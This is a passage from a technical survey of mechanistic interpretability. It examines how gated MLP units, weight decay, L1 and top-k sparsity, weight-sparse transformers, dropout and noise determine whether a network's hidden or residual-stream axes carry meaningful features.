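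For language models, meaningful output directions came from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned collection. One feature was active on negations such as "not" and "never" and promoted positive words such as "good" and "safe". Its matrix had two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, and their eigenvectors alone predicted the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66. For most SAE features in three models, two eigenvectors gave correlations above 0.75, counting only inputs on which the feature was active.

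These correlations depend heavily on the SAE. Training one for 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error barely changed. Pearce and colleagues also warn that an eigenvector is not guaranteed to have a single meaning. Since the formula squares vᵢ·x, an eigenvector responds equally to a pattern and its negative. In the workshop paper, one eigenvector for the digit 1 covered strokes with two different slopes. The experiments include no matching test of single hidden units, so they show that eigenvectors are useful but not that they are more useful than single units.

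The method doesn't apply directly to SwiGLU, which most existing models use, so Pearce and colleagues converted TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter SwiGLU model, by gradually making its activation function linear during 400 million tokens of further training. The final loss was about 0.05 higher than with ordinary further training.

### The two signs of a gated unit

A ReLU unit's activation is never negative, so it makes sense to look for the inputs that make it large. A gated unit's activation can also be strongly negative, in which case the layer subtracts the unit's output vector o instead of adding it. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, give a hypothetical example in which the gate responds when a verb is likely to come next, and u and o both point along the direction for the word "review". When a verb is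 likely, the unit strengthens whatever evidence for or against "review" is already in the residual stream.

The sign of a unit's activation is arbitrary, because negating both u and o flips it without changing the layer's output. A list of the inputs with the highest activations therefore shows only one half of the unit's behavior, and which half it shows is a matter of chance.

A bilinear unit is positive when g·x and u·x are both positive or both negative. SiLU suppresses the second case but doesn't remove it. Its output falls to a minimum of −0.28 at an input of about −1.28, then returns toward zero as the input decreases further. A gate value of −1.28 and an up value of −10 give an activation of about 2.8. Negative gate values may matter in practice. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) reports that zeroing only the negative inputs to the activation function in a small,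 selected group of units sharply reduced performance on grammar tests. Doing the same to many more units outside that group left performance largely intact.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, handle the ambiguity by treating each gated unit as two features, one for each sign. They associate the positive feature with the direction u + g and the negative one with u − g, the two directions in the xy identity. These directions depend on the relative lengths of u and g, which SwiGLU leaves arbitrary because u can be rescaled. For inputs of fixed length, a bilinear unit is largest along the sum of g and u after each has been scaled to length 1. The plain sum is close to this direction unless the lengths are very unequal. If g and u are perpendicular and one is twice as long as the other, the two directions still have a cosine similarity of 0.95.

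Gerstner and Schütze found that g and u are nearly perpendicular in many units of the 12 gated models they studied, even when both seem to represent the same concept. They call this "double checking" because the unit responds strongly only if both directions are present in the input. But Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026) report in *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* that g and u become more aligned during long training with weight decay, and that this alignment makes SwiGLU a source of outliers in 4-bit training.

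### Single units in trained models

*Stochastic activations* (2025) reports that in models with 1.5 billion parameters, 94.8% of values after the activation function were exactly zero with ReLU, compared with 0.0002% with SiLU. Exact zeros are a clear sign of privileged axes, because almost any rotation would remove them. Axes can also be privileged without exact zeros. Many values in gated models are still small enough to ignore, a pattern that *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) calls effective sparsity.

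Whether those small values matter depends on the task. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the hidden units that Llama 3.1 8B, a SwiGLU model, uses to make verbs agree with their subjects. They ranked units by their estimated effect on the choice between verb forms such as "is" and "are", kept the highest-ranked ones and set the rest to their average values. Keeping about 200 units preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb, and setting only those 200 to their averages removed nearly all of it. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features did no better. The test covers only four sentence templates with a clear grammatical contrast, so other behaviors may need many more units.

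Shabalin and Piotrowski provide broader evidence by comparing hidden units with the features of transcoders. A transcoder is a wide, sparse network trained to imitate an MLP layer using only the layer's inputs and outputs, so its training data doesn't identify the hidden units' axes. Even so, many transcoder features closely matched the weights of a single hidden unit, with cosine similarities above 0.6 or 0.7 for both the input and output directions. Random directions in thousands of dimensions would almost never match that well.

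In late layers of Gemma models, such "neuron features" accounted for 57.9% of all feature activations in a 1-billion-parameter model and 82.8% in a 27-billion-parameter one. In one layer of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, a transcoder with 256,000 features matched 93% of the hidden units. Two transcoders trained from different random starts shared only a minority of their features, and in most configurations more than half of the shared features were neuron features.

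The xy identity shows that a bilinear function does not always determine its units, but in late layers of these gated models, a transcoder recovered most of the units' directions from the function and the data alone. The evidence is weaker for early layers, where neuron features were rare, and it mainly concerns large activations. Transcoders are also trained to use sparse features, which may favor the units over other valid decompositions.

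A recovered unit need not have a single meaning. In an automated test, the inputs that activated a unit most strongly were about as consistent as those for a transcoder feature, but units did noticeably worse when Shabalin and Piotrowski sampled inputs from the unit's whole range of activations. In their test of 1,500 two-word phrases, the selected transcoder feature activated most strongly on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, compared with close to zero for single units. For the concept "red", Gemma 3 4B used three units that each responded to several unrelated things. Transcoder features with a clear meaning combined two to four units.

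Small models can distribute a computation even more widely. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) describes gated transformers trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic), a task where networks often represent numbers as waves of different frequencies. On a measure of how strongly a direction concentrates on one frequency, single units scored 0.17, while the leading principal component scored 0.48 with SiLU and 0.49 with GELU. The wave structure is therefore clearer in combinations of units than in single units.

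None of these experiments compares how easy single units are to interpret in SwiGLU models and in otherwise identical ReLU or GELU models. The differences in exact zeros and in signs suggest that gated units are harder to interpret from a list of top activations, but they don't show whether the units are less meaningful.

### The hidden layer and the residual stream

A gated layer privileges the basis of its hidden units. The three weight matrices through which it reads from and writes to the residual stream can absorb any rotation of the stream without changing the hidden activations, so neither the product nor φ privileges the stream's coordinates.

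Arora and colleagues' measurements fit this distinction. When they repeated their search on the coordinates of the MLP layers' outputs, which go directly into the residual stream, they needed about 100 times as many coordinates as they had needed hidden units to get a similar effect. They attribute this to the elementwise nonlinearity privileging the hidden axes but not the output axes. The product alone should produce the same contrast, so the experiment can't separate the two causes. It also had no rotation control, so it can't rule out that Adam made the output axes slightly better than random ones.

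## Weight decay and other squared penalties

Weight decay pulls every weight toward zero during training. In its classic form, L2 regularization, it adds λ/2 times the sum of all squared weights to the loss, where λ sets the strength. This sum is the squared length of the weight vector, so rotating the axes doesn't change the penalty.

The sum of the squared entries of a matrix W equals the sum of the diagonal entries of WᵀW. Rotating the hidden layer turns W into RW and leaves WᵀW unchanged, as in the calculation for Muon, so the penalty stays the same. This holds even if different matrices have different values of λ, because a rotation acts on each matrix as a whole. Uniform weight decay therefore can't select axes in a linear hidden layer, or in a residual stream whose normalization layers each have a single gain.

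Weight decay rules out stretches. The weights w₁ = w₂ = 1 and the weights w₁ = 10, w₂ = 0.1 have the same product, but their squares sum to 2 and 100.01. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, point out the matrix version, which is that the squared entries of a matrix and its inverse have the smallest combined total when the matrix is a rotation. In a linear hidden layer, uniform weight decay narrows the changes of basis that leave the loss unchanged from all invertible maps to rotations.

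### Linear autoencoders

We can test this exactly in a linear autoencoder, which compresses its input to k latent coordinates with a matrix W₁ and reconstructs it with a matrix W₂. The best reconstruction keeps the top k principal directions, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. Without a penalty, the latent coordinates can be any invertible mixture of these directions.

Kunin and colleagues add λ(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²) to the squared reconstruction error, where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. They prove that W₁ = W₂ᵀ wherever the gradient is zero, and that the best solutions are

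W₂ = U(I − λΣ⁻²)^(1/2) Oᵀ,

provided each of the k directions varies enough to survive the penalty. The columns of U are the principal directions, the diagonal matrix Σ² holds the sum of squares of the data along each one, and O is any rotation. Since O is arbitrary, no latent coordinate needs to correspond to a principal direction. One can still calculate the principal directions from W₂, as its left singular vectors, so the trained weights contain them even though the axes don't display them.

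Unequal penalties fix the axes. In *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020) give each latent coordinate its own penalty strength. At the minimum, the coordinate with the weakest penalty represents the direction with the most variance, the coordinate with the next weakest penalty represents the direction with the next most variance, and so on. Only the sign of each coordinate remains undetermined. Every local minimum is also a global one.

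Gradient descent reaches this solution slowly. It first finds the right subspace, which lowers the loss quickly, and then has to rotate the axes along a nearly flat valley. The condition number, the ratio of the steepest to the shallowest curvature at the minimum, indicates how slow this second stage is. Bao and colleagues prove that it is at least

2(k − 1)(σ₁² − σₖ²) Σᵢ (σᵢ² − σₖ²) / (σ₁²σₖ²),

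where σᵢ² is the variance along the i-th principal direction and the sum runs from i = 2 to k − 1. If ten latent coordinates have variances of 10, 9, ..., 1, the bound is about 583. For twenty with variances of 20, 19, ..., 1, it is about 6,173. These figures assume the best possible choice of penalties.

In experiments on handwritten digits with 20 latent coordinates, the uniform penalty failed to align the axes, while unequal penalties aligned them slowly. Adam was faster than gradient descent with momentum. On synthetic data with many latent coordinates, neither optimizer came close to alignment within 50,000 passes over the data. The loss was lower for certain axes, but training was too short to reach them.

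### The cost of a unit

Weight decay acts differently in a layer that already has separate units. Suppose a ReLU unit has input weights of length a and output weights of length b. Because the two can exchange length freely, what matters is the product s = ab. Its cheapest split follows from

(a² + b²)/2 = |ab| + (|a| − |b|)²/2 ≥ |s|,

with equality when |a| = |b|. Once each unit has balanced its weights in this way, weight decay on the layer amounts to a penalty of λ Σ|sᵢ|, the kind of absolute-value penalty that favors sparsity. It applies to whole units instead of single weights.

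A penalty on |s| can remove a unit entirely because the penalty's slope doesn't shrink as s approaches zero. For a one-dimensional autoencoder whose data have a sum of squares of 4, Kunin and colleagues' formulas show that penalizing w₁² + w₂² gives an optimal product w₂w₁ of 0.75 at λ = 1 and exactly 0 for any λ of 4 or more. Penalizing the square of the product instead gives 0.80 at λ = 1 and still 0.44 at λ = 5.

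Training moves weights toward this balance. *A preference for local interaction between layers emerges during training* (2026) measures the imbalance between neighboring layers with a matrix, and finds that weight decay removes a fraction 2ηλ of it at each step, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the imbalance would halve in about 3,500 steps. A ReLU adds a term that can sustain the imbalance, but only for pairs of units that are active on different inputs. This term is zero for a unit paired with itself, so it does not prevent the unit's incoming and outgoing weights from balancing.

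For a gated unit, let a, b and c be the lengths of the gate, up and output vectors, and let s = abc. The inequality between arithmetic and geometric means then gives

a² + b² + c² ≥ 3|s|^(2/3),

with equality when all three lengths are the same. This penalty favors few units more strongly. Replacing a ReLU unit with two identical copies of half the size costs nothing extra, because |s/2| + |s/2| = |s|. For a gated unit, the same replacement raises the cost by 26%, and four quarter-size copies raise it by 59%.

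Small gated units also have difficulty growing. If all three lengths equal a small number t, the loss gradient for each is proportional to t², while the weight decay term is proportional to t. When t is small enough, weight decay therefore shrinks the unit, however useful it might become. In a ReLU unit, both terms are proportional to t, so a sufficiently useful unit can grow even from a very small size.

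The three-factor formula is exact for bilinear and ReGLU layers, where scaling any one of the three vectors up and another down by the same factor leaves the output unchanged. In SwiGLU, this works only for the up and output vectors. Copying a unit still increases the penalty, because each copy needs its own gate vector.

### From units to singular values

Weight decay does not privilege individual units in a linear hidden layer. If W₂W₁ = M, the smallest possible value of (‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²)/2 is the nuclear norm of M, the sum of its singular values. Weight decay therefore favors few directions, just as it favors few units in a ReLU layer, but the directions may lie at any angle to the axes. Rotating the hidden layer changes how each direction is spread across the units but leaves the total penalty the same.

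Weight decay amplifies basis privilege that something else has created, such as separate normalization gains for each coordinate of the residual stream. A gain γⱼ multiplies column j of the next weight matrix. If weight decay applies to both, the smallest penalty that can produce a given combined column is proportional to that column's length. The smallest total penalty is then proportional to the sum of the column lengths, which depends on the axes. For a combined matrix with the single row (1, 0), the sum is 1, but rotating the stream by 45 degrees turns the row into (0.71, 0.71) and raises the sum to 1.41.

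Some training setups apply weight decay to gains and others don't. Hernández-Cano, Schlag and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale*, note that developers generally exempt the gains that normalize queries and keys. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) describes small transformers trained with weight decay on all parameters, including those of LayerNorm. With λ = 0.8, the rows of the query and key matrices became shorter and more parallel than without weight decay. This is weak evidence about axes because penalizing the nuclear norm also favors low-rank matrices, and the rows of a rank-one matrix are parallel in every basis.

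### L2 with Adam, and AdamW

Weight decay can depend on the axes because of how the optimizer applies it. If the loss includes an L2 penalty, the penalty's gradient λw goes into Adam's running averages along with the gradient from the data. Adam then divides the averaged sum by √v, which differs from weight to weight.

Suppose two weights both equal 1, λ is 0.001, and their data gradients fluctuate around zero with typical sizes of 1 and 0.01. Adam shrinks the first weight by about 0.001η per step and the second by about 0.1η, a hundred times faster. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees gives both gradients a typical size of 0.71, so both weights shrink at the same relative rate. The penalty is rotation-invariant, and the dependence on the axes comes from Adam dividing each coordinate's gradient by its typical size.

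In the extreme case where a weight receives no gradient from the data, Adam divides λw by roughly its own size, so the weight initially moves toward zero by about η per step, regardless of λ or the weight's value. Under gradient descent, a penalty on |w| has the same effect, and that penalty, unlike a squared one, depends on the axes.

AdamW keeps weight decay out of Adam's running averages. It multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ and applies Adam's step for the data gradient separately. Multiplying all weights by the same number gives the same result whether it is done before or after any rotation, so the weight decay has no preferred axes, although Adam's step still does.

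AdamW also changes where training settles. With an L2 term in the loss, Adam can stop only where the penalized loss has zero gradient, so the formulas for |s|, |s|^(2/3) and the nuclear norm describe its possible endpoints. Under AdamW, training settles where the shrinkage balances a step that Adam has already rescaled for each weight, so the formulas are only a guide and the endpoints can depend on the axes.

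### Alignment of gate and up weights

Weight decay may also explain why some SwiGLU units produce extreme activations late in training. In *Scaling FP8 training to trillion-token LLMs*, Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues (2024) trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in FP8, an 8-bit number format, and the loss diverged after about 200 billion tokens. In a unit that produced outliers, the gate vector g and the up vector u were almost uncorrelated after 8 billion tokens. Their correlation rose sharply between 125 and 210 billion tokens, while both vectors grew longer. In other units, they became strongly anticorrelated.

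For large positive gate values, a SwiGLU unit is close to the product (g·x)(u·x). If θ is the angle between g and u, the largest value that this product can reach for an input of length ‖x‖ is

‖g‖‖u‖‖x‖²(1 + cos θ)/2.

Turning perpendicular vectors until they are parallel therefore only doubles the maximum. Most of the increase in a very large outlier must come from longer weights or from inputs more closely aligned with them.

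Fishman and colleagues offer a proof that L2 regularization causes the alignment. They assume that training has reached a point with zero gradient, and that the gate's sigmoid is nearly flat at every training input. In the outlier unit, gate values exceeded 1 in absolute size for about 99% of tokens, although the sigmoid still has an appreciable slope at 1. Setting the gradients for u and g to zero gives

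u = Ag and g = Au,

where A is a symmetric matrix, a weighted sum of xxᵀ over the training inputs. They conclude that u must equal g or −g.

The equations guarantee that u and g have equal length, because u·u = u·Ag = Au·g = g·g, but not that they are aligned. If A is diagonal with entries 1 and −1, for example, then u = (1, 1) and g = (1, −1) satisfy both equations and are perpendicular. Alignment needs a further condition. For instance, if the inputs that matter to the unit lie almost along one direction v, then A is close to a multiple of vvᵀ, so Ag and Au both point along v.

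Some of the most extreme units seem to meet this condition. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) studied the few residual-stream coordinates in which Llama 2 7B has enormous values on certain tokens. For each coordinate, they combined the hidden units' contributions into a symmetric matrix, as Pearce and colleagues did for bilinear layers. A single eigenvector dominated each matrix, and it was nearly the same for all these coordinates. The hidden units with the largest output weights to these coordinates had nearly parallel gate and up vectors.

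In many ordinary units, by contrast, Gerstner and Schütze found the two vectors nearly perpendicular. This is consistent with the corrected proof but contradicts the original conclusion, at least for units with saturated gates. The proof also concerns an L2 term in the loss, while Llama 2's training used AdamW, whose rescaled steps would give different equations.

The increase in alignment that Dong and colleagues reported is broader evidence, because they averaged the absolute cosine similarity between gate and up vectors within each layer. This average was higher in a Qwen model with ordinary softmax attention than in a model with gated linear attention, which has no softmax. They cite Fishman and colleagues' theorem for the role of weight decay, but an increase during training doesn't isolate that role, since the weights also change in many other ways. Comparing long runs with and without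 decay would be a more direct test.

Alignment is probably not the whole explanation for the outliers either. Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained a model in FP8 for 420 billion tokens, using an ungated activation function that grows quadratically. Training was smooth, and kurtosis was orders of magnitude lower than in a standard Llama model. But they also moved the normalization layers and changed the attention, so the result shows that quadratic growth can be harmless in a suitable architecture but doesn't establish that it is harmless in Llama. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) reports activation spikes in an MLP without a gate and attributes them to a few tokens whose vectors align with particular rows of the up matrix.

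Rotating the residual stream doesn't change the angle between g and u, because (Rg)·(Ru) = g·u. Alignment can therefore make individual hidden units stand out, but it doesn't favor any axis of the stream. Sun and colleagues found unusually large output weights from the aligned units to the extreme coordinates. A squared penalty can't explain that concentration, because it is the same for all output vectors of a given length, whether they lie on one axis or spread over all of them.

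### Activity penalties on nonnegative units

A squared penalty can apply to activations instead of weights. It penalizes large activations, much as a neuron uses energy when it fires. On its own, this penalty doesn't depend on the axes either, but Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) prove in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* that it can align single units with single features if activations can't be negative.

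Their first theorem concerns independent factors e₁, ..., eₖ, such as an object's color and size. The factors all have mean 0, the same variance, and values from −a to a. The activations are z = Me + b, where M mixes the factors and b is a vector of constant offsets. Every activation must be at least zero, and the total variance of the units is fixed at C, so the network can't reduce its energy by setting every activation to zero.

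The average squared length of z equals the total variance plus the sum of the squared offsets. Since the variance is fixed, only the offsets can lower the cost. To keep unit j from going negative, its offset must be at least a times the sum of |Mⱼₖ| over the factors, so the smallest possible cost for a given M is

C + a² Σⱼ (Σₖ |Mⱼₖ|)².

A unit with weights (0.8, −0.6) on two factors has the same variance as a unit with weights (1, 0), but it needs an offset of 1.4a instead of a, so its squared offset is almost twice as large. In general, squaring the inner sum produces the squares Mⱼₖ² and a positive cross term for each pair of factors that the unit mixes. The squares add up to a constant because the variance is fixed, so the penalty is lowest when every unit responds to at most one factor.

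Requiring activations to be nonnegative breaks the rotational symmetry, because most rotations would make some activations negative. Without this requirement, all offsets could be zero and the penalty would be exactly C for every choice of M.

The data determine which features end up on the axes. Two independent factors fill a rectangle, including the corners where both are at their extremes. If the pair instead filled a diamond with |e₁| + |e₂| ≤ a, a unit that weighted both factors by 0.71 would need an offset of only 0.71a, compared with a for a unit that responded to one factor. The axes with the lowest penalty would then lie at 45 degrees to the factors.

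A second theorem covers networks that observe only a mixture of the factors and must reconstruct it with a linear readout. The original version was wrong. A later correction adds two assumptions: the activations depend linearly on the factors, and the sum of the squared readout weights is fixed. Without a limit on the readout, a network could make its activations tiny and its readout weights huge. The theorem also requires the mixing matrix to have perpendicular columns of equal length.

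In their experiments, Whittington and colleagues replace the fixed readout size with a penalty on squared weights. Shallow linear networks with six hidden factors learned separate units for each factor when training combined nonnegativity, an activity penalty and a weight penalty, but learned mixed units when any one of these was removed. In ReLU networks with five hidden layers, every layer separated the factors when the task was linear, but only the later layers did when the inputs were nonlinear functions of the factors.

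The theorems don't limit how many units represent the same factor. Four copies of a unit, each with its activity and readout weights halved, reconstruct the data as well as the original unit and have the same total penalty. The theorems also don't apply to gated units or to the residual stream, since both can take negative values.

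## Sparsity penalties, dropout and noise

A squared penalty on activations aligns units with features only if the activations can't be negative. An L1 penalty, which adds up absolute values instead of squares, selects axes even when they can be negative. The vector (1, 0) and its 45-degree rotation (0.71, 0.71) both have a length, or L2 norm, of 1, but their L1 norms are 1 and 1.41. Penalizing the L1 norm of a hidden layer's activations therefore breaks rotational symmetry even in a linear network. The only symmetries left are reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs.

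In a layer of width d, a vector of length 1 has an L1 norm of 1 if it lies on an axis and about 0.8√d if it points in a random direction. The difference grows with width, and for 768 coordinates the random vector's L1 norm is about 22.

### Which features end up on the axes

The axes with the lowest L1 penalty are not always those of the features that generated the data. Independent component analysis (ICA) deals with the related problem of recovering independent sources from a linear mixture. Rescaling the mixture to have the same variance in every direction leaves only a rotation to find. That rotation is unique, up to the order and signs of the sources, if at most one source is Gaussian. Two independent Gaussian sources with equal variance form a cloud that looks the same from every angle, so no method can tell which axes produced it.

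The table gives the expected L1 norm for two independent sources with a variance of 1.

| Distribution of each source | Each source on its own axis | Axes rotated by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Sparse: 0 on 90% of inputs, otherwise ±3.16 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Uniform between −1.73 and 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.63 |

The expected L1 penalty is the same at every angle for Gaussian sources, lower on the true axes for sparse sources, and lower on the wrong axes for uniform sources. An L1 penalty therefore favors the true axes only if the sources are sparse. Being non-Gaussian is not enough, although ICA can recover uniform sources by other means.

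Like the activity penalty on nonnegative units, it needs a limit on the readout weights, such as weight decay, so that the network can't reduce the penalty just by shrinking its activations.

Dictionary learning assumes sparsity instead of independence. It describes each input as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a learned dictionary, usually with an L1 penalty on the weights and a fixed length for the vectors. The dictionary can contain more vectors than the data have dimensions. With enough varied data, the vectors are still unique up to order and sign if each input uses few of them and no two are too similar. But a layer with fewer coordinates than features can't give every feature its own axis, so some features must share an axis or lie between axes, as in superposition.

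An L1 penalty can also favor axes that mix features if the features often occur together. Suppose two perpendicular features each have size 1 when present. On their own axes, the L1 norm is 1 when one is present and 2 when both are. On axes rotated by 45 degrees, it is 1.41 in either case. The rotated axes therefore have the lower average penalty if both features are present in more than 41% of the inputs that contain at least one. Independent features reach this point when each is present in more than 59% of all inputs, so the features needn't be correlated. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) likewise attributes mixed features in sparse autoencoders to frequent co-occurrence rather than correlation.

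### Activations, weights and top-k limits

Sparsity can apply to activations or to weights. An L1 penalty on activations favors few active units on each input, though different inputs can use different units. Weight decay instead induces unit sparsity that removes a unit for all inputs. An L1 penalty on weights favors few connections, but a unit with a single connection may still be active on every input. Weight sparsity can also privilege the residual stream's axes, because rotating the stream generally makes a unit that reads from one coordinate read from all of them.

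A top-k limit keeps the k largest entries of a vector and sets the rest to zero. It changes the function the network computes, whereas a penalty changes only the loss. With k = 1, the vector (3, 1) becomes (3, 0), but rotating (3, 1) by 45 degrees, applying the limit and rotating back gives (2, 2). Top-k isn't elementwise, because whether it keeps an entry depends on the others, but it privileges the native axes just as clearly as an elementwise activation function does.

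An L1 penalty also shrinks the entries that survive, while top-k leaves them at full size. Minimizing (h − a)²/2 + λ|h| over h gives the target a moved toward zero by λ, stopping at zero. With λ = 0.2, a target of 1 becomes 0.8 and a target of 0.1 becomes 0.

### Features that share a unit by chance

Even when an L1 penalty aligns every feature with an axis, some units can end up representing two features. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) call this incidental polysemanticity. Polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated features, appeared even in networks with at least as many units as features. Such networks don't need superposition, the usual explanation for polysemantic units, to represent every feature.

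Their research report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, describes an autoencoder with n features, m hidden units and m at least as large as n. Only one feature is present at a time. If Wᵢ is the hidden vector for feature i, the loss is

Σᵢ [(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² + λ‖Wᵢ‖₁].

The first term pushes each vector toward length 1, the second penalizes overlap between features, and the third is the L1 penalty. The only ReLU is on the output, so only the L1 penalty privileges the hidden axes.

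Ignoring overlap and constant factors, a weight of absolute size w grows at the rate

(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)w − λ.

The growth term is proportional to the weight, while the L1 term is the same for all weights. Weights above λ/(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) therefore grow and smaller ones shrink. This threshold rises as the vector approaches length 1, until only one coordinate is left, usually the one that happened to be largest at the start.

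Two features have the same largest coordinate with probability 1/m. If their weights on it have the same sign, they interfere and the unit loses at least one of them. If the signs are opposite, the output ReLU removes the interference, so the unit keeps both. With n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features and a 1/2 chance of opposite signs, about n²/(4m) units should end up with two features. For 256 features, this is 64 shared units when m = 256 and 4 when m = 4,096. Experiments over this range of widths fitted the formula fairly well. All the trained weights were 0 or close to ±1, so the features were fully aligned with the axes.

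Widening the layer is an inefficient way to reduce the number of shared units. With 256 features, the layer needs 16,384 units before the expected number of shared units falls to one. *Incidental polysemanticity* proposes duplicating a shared unit, halving the outgoing weights, adding a little noise to the incoming weights and training further, in the hope that each copy keeps one feature.

The result may depend on features never occurring together. One reader predicted that shared units would largely disappear if features could co-occur, because two features with opposite signs on one unit would then cancel. The reply was that unrelated features rarely co-occur in practice, but that the effect of co-occurrence would be worth measuring. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes more generally that a unit responding to several features is not enough to show that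 a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

### Sparse activations in language models

Activation functions can make language models sparse without an L1 penalty. *BitSparse* (2026) measured the share of zeros in MLP layers that use squared ReLU. In a 162-million-parameter transformer, the share rose from about 50% at the start of training to 82%. The initial 50% is expected if random weights make half of the ReLU's inputs negative. In Nemotron-H, an 8-billion-parameter model, the share was 92.7% overall and at least 91.7% in each of 256 batches.

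In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) add an L1 penalty to gated MLP layers and replace the usual SiLU on the gate with a ReLU, so a unit is exactly zero whenever its gate value is zero or negative. The penalty is the average absolute activation over units, tokens and layers, multiplied by an adjustable coefficient. They report that a mild penalty made more than 99% of activations zero with negligible effect on downstream tasks.

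The ReLU and the product of gate and up values already privilege the hidden axes, so this experiment doesn't isolate the L1 penalty as a source of privilege. It does suggest that the penalty makes the layer much sparser than an activation function alone does. The 94.8% of zeros reported earlier for ReLU models leaves 5.2% of units active, and the share here would be less than one-fifth of that, though the models aren't directly comparable.

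Each unit's scale is arbitrary in a gated layer, so the L1 penalty can fall without the activations becoming sparser. Counting exact zeros avoids this problem, but the average count can hide large differences between inputs. Cetin and colleagues found that some tokens activated far more units than average, often by orders of magnitude.

The potential for effective sparsity may also increase with size in models without activations that are exactly zero. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* reports this trend across several model families.

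### Transformers with sparse weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models at OpenAI in which most weights are exactly zero. The models were GPT-2-style transformers, typically with 8 layers and 2,048 residual-stream coordinates, trained on Python code. After each AdamW step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero, gradually keeping fewer entries as training went on. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

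To measure how concentrated the computation was, they wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss, where a circuit is a set of coordinates and the nonzero weights that connect them. They kept all other coordinates at their average values. The sparse models needed circuits about one-sixteenth as large as those of dense models with equal pretraining loss. Disabling only the circuit severely reduced performance.

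The circuit for closing strings had 12 nodes and 9 connections. One MLP unit was positive for both kinds of opening quote, and another was positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head used the first unit to find the opening quote and copied the second unit's value to the end of the string.

Some residual-stream coordinates also had clear meanings. In a circuit for counting brackets, one coordinate represented how deeply lists were nested. The circuit computed this depth by averaging over the text so far, so the researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause errors. The model did make these errors, as did similarly capable dense models.

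These models had other sources of basis privilege besides weight sparsity. The MLP layers used GELU, an elementwise activation function. Gao and colleagues also applied a top-k limit in most places in the network, including where layers read from and write to the residual stream, and usually kept a quarter of the entries. AdamW may be another source, although they set its ε to 0.1 instead of the typical 10⁻⁸, which probably made it behave more like gradient descent.

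Two comparisons suggest that weight sparsity still has its own effect. The kurtosis of residual-stream activations rose as the weights became sparser, although a few large coordinates could cause this. Weight sparsity also allowed more coordinates to be active at once before features became mixed. A moderate top-k limit improved the trade-off between performance and circuit size, but a strict one made it worse.

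*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers have an understandable role, far more than in dense models. Each weight connects one coordinate to another, so this would be surprising if the coordinates were arbitrary.

Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, both to train and to run, as dense models of similar ability. Setting more weights to zero also raised the loss when the total number of weights was fixed. They had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. Even in the successful models, some concepts were spread over several coordinates that also had other functions.

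### Dropout and fixed noise

Dropout randomly sets activations to zero during training. Suppose a linear readout computes w·h from hidden activations h and should output t. Dropout keeps each activation with probability p and divides the surviving ones by p, so the average output stays the same. Each term wᵢhᵢ then has a variance of wᵢ²hᵢ²(1 − p)/p. Because the coordinates drop out independently, these variances add up, and the expected squared error is

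(t − w·h)² + [(1 − p)/p] Σᵢ wᵢ²hᵢ².

The second term is dropout's extra penalty, and it depends on the basis. If w and h are both (1, 0), the sum is 1. If both are (0.71, 0.71), w·h is still 1, but the sum is 0.5. Dropout therefore favors the rotated version, in which losing one coordinate removes only half the signal.

The same preference appears in a linear network with more than one feature. Consider a network with two hidden units that computes a map with singular values 3 and 1 from uncorrelated inputs of variance 1. If each unit handles one singular direction, with its incoming and outgoing weights balanced, the penalty is proportional to 3² + 1² = 10. Rotating the hidden layer by 45 degrees makes the two units contribute equally, and the penalty becomes proportional to 2² + 2² = 8, the lowest possible value. Dropout privileges the native axes in that it treats them differently from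 rotated ones, but here it encourages features to lie between them.

Noise added independently to each coordinate can privilege a basis only if it differs between coordinates, depends on their values or is non-Gaussian. Noise with the same variance σ² on every coordinate raises the expected squared error of a linear readout w by σ²‖w‖², which is the same in any rotated basis. If the noise is also Gaussian, rotation leaves its whole distribution unchanged, so it favors no axes even when later layers are nonlinear.

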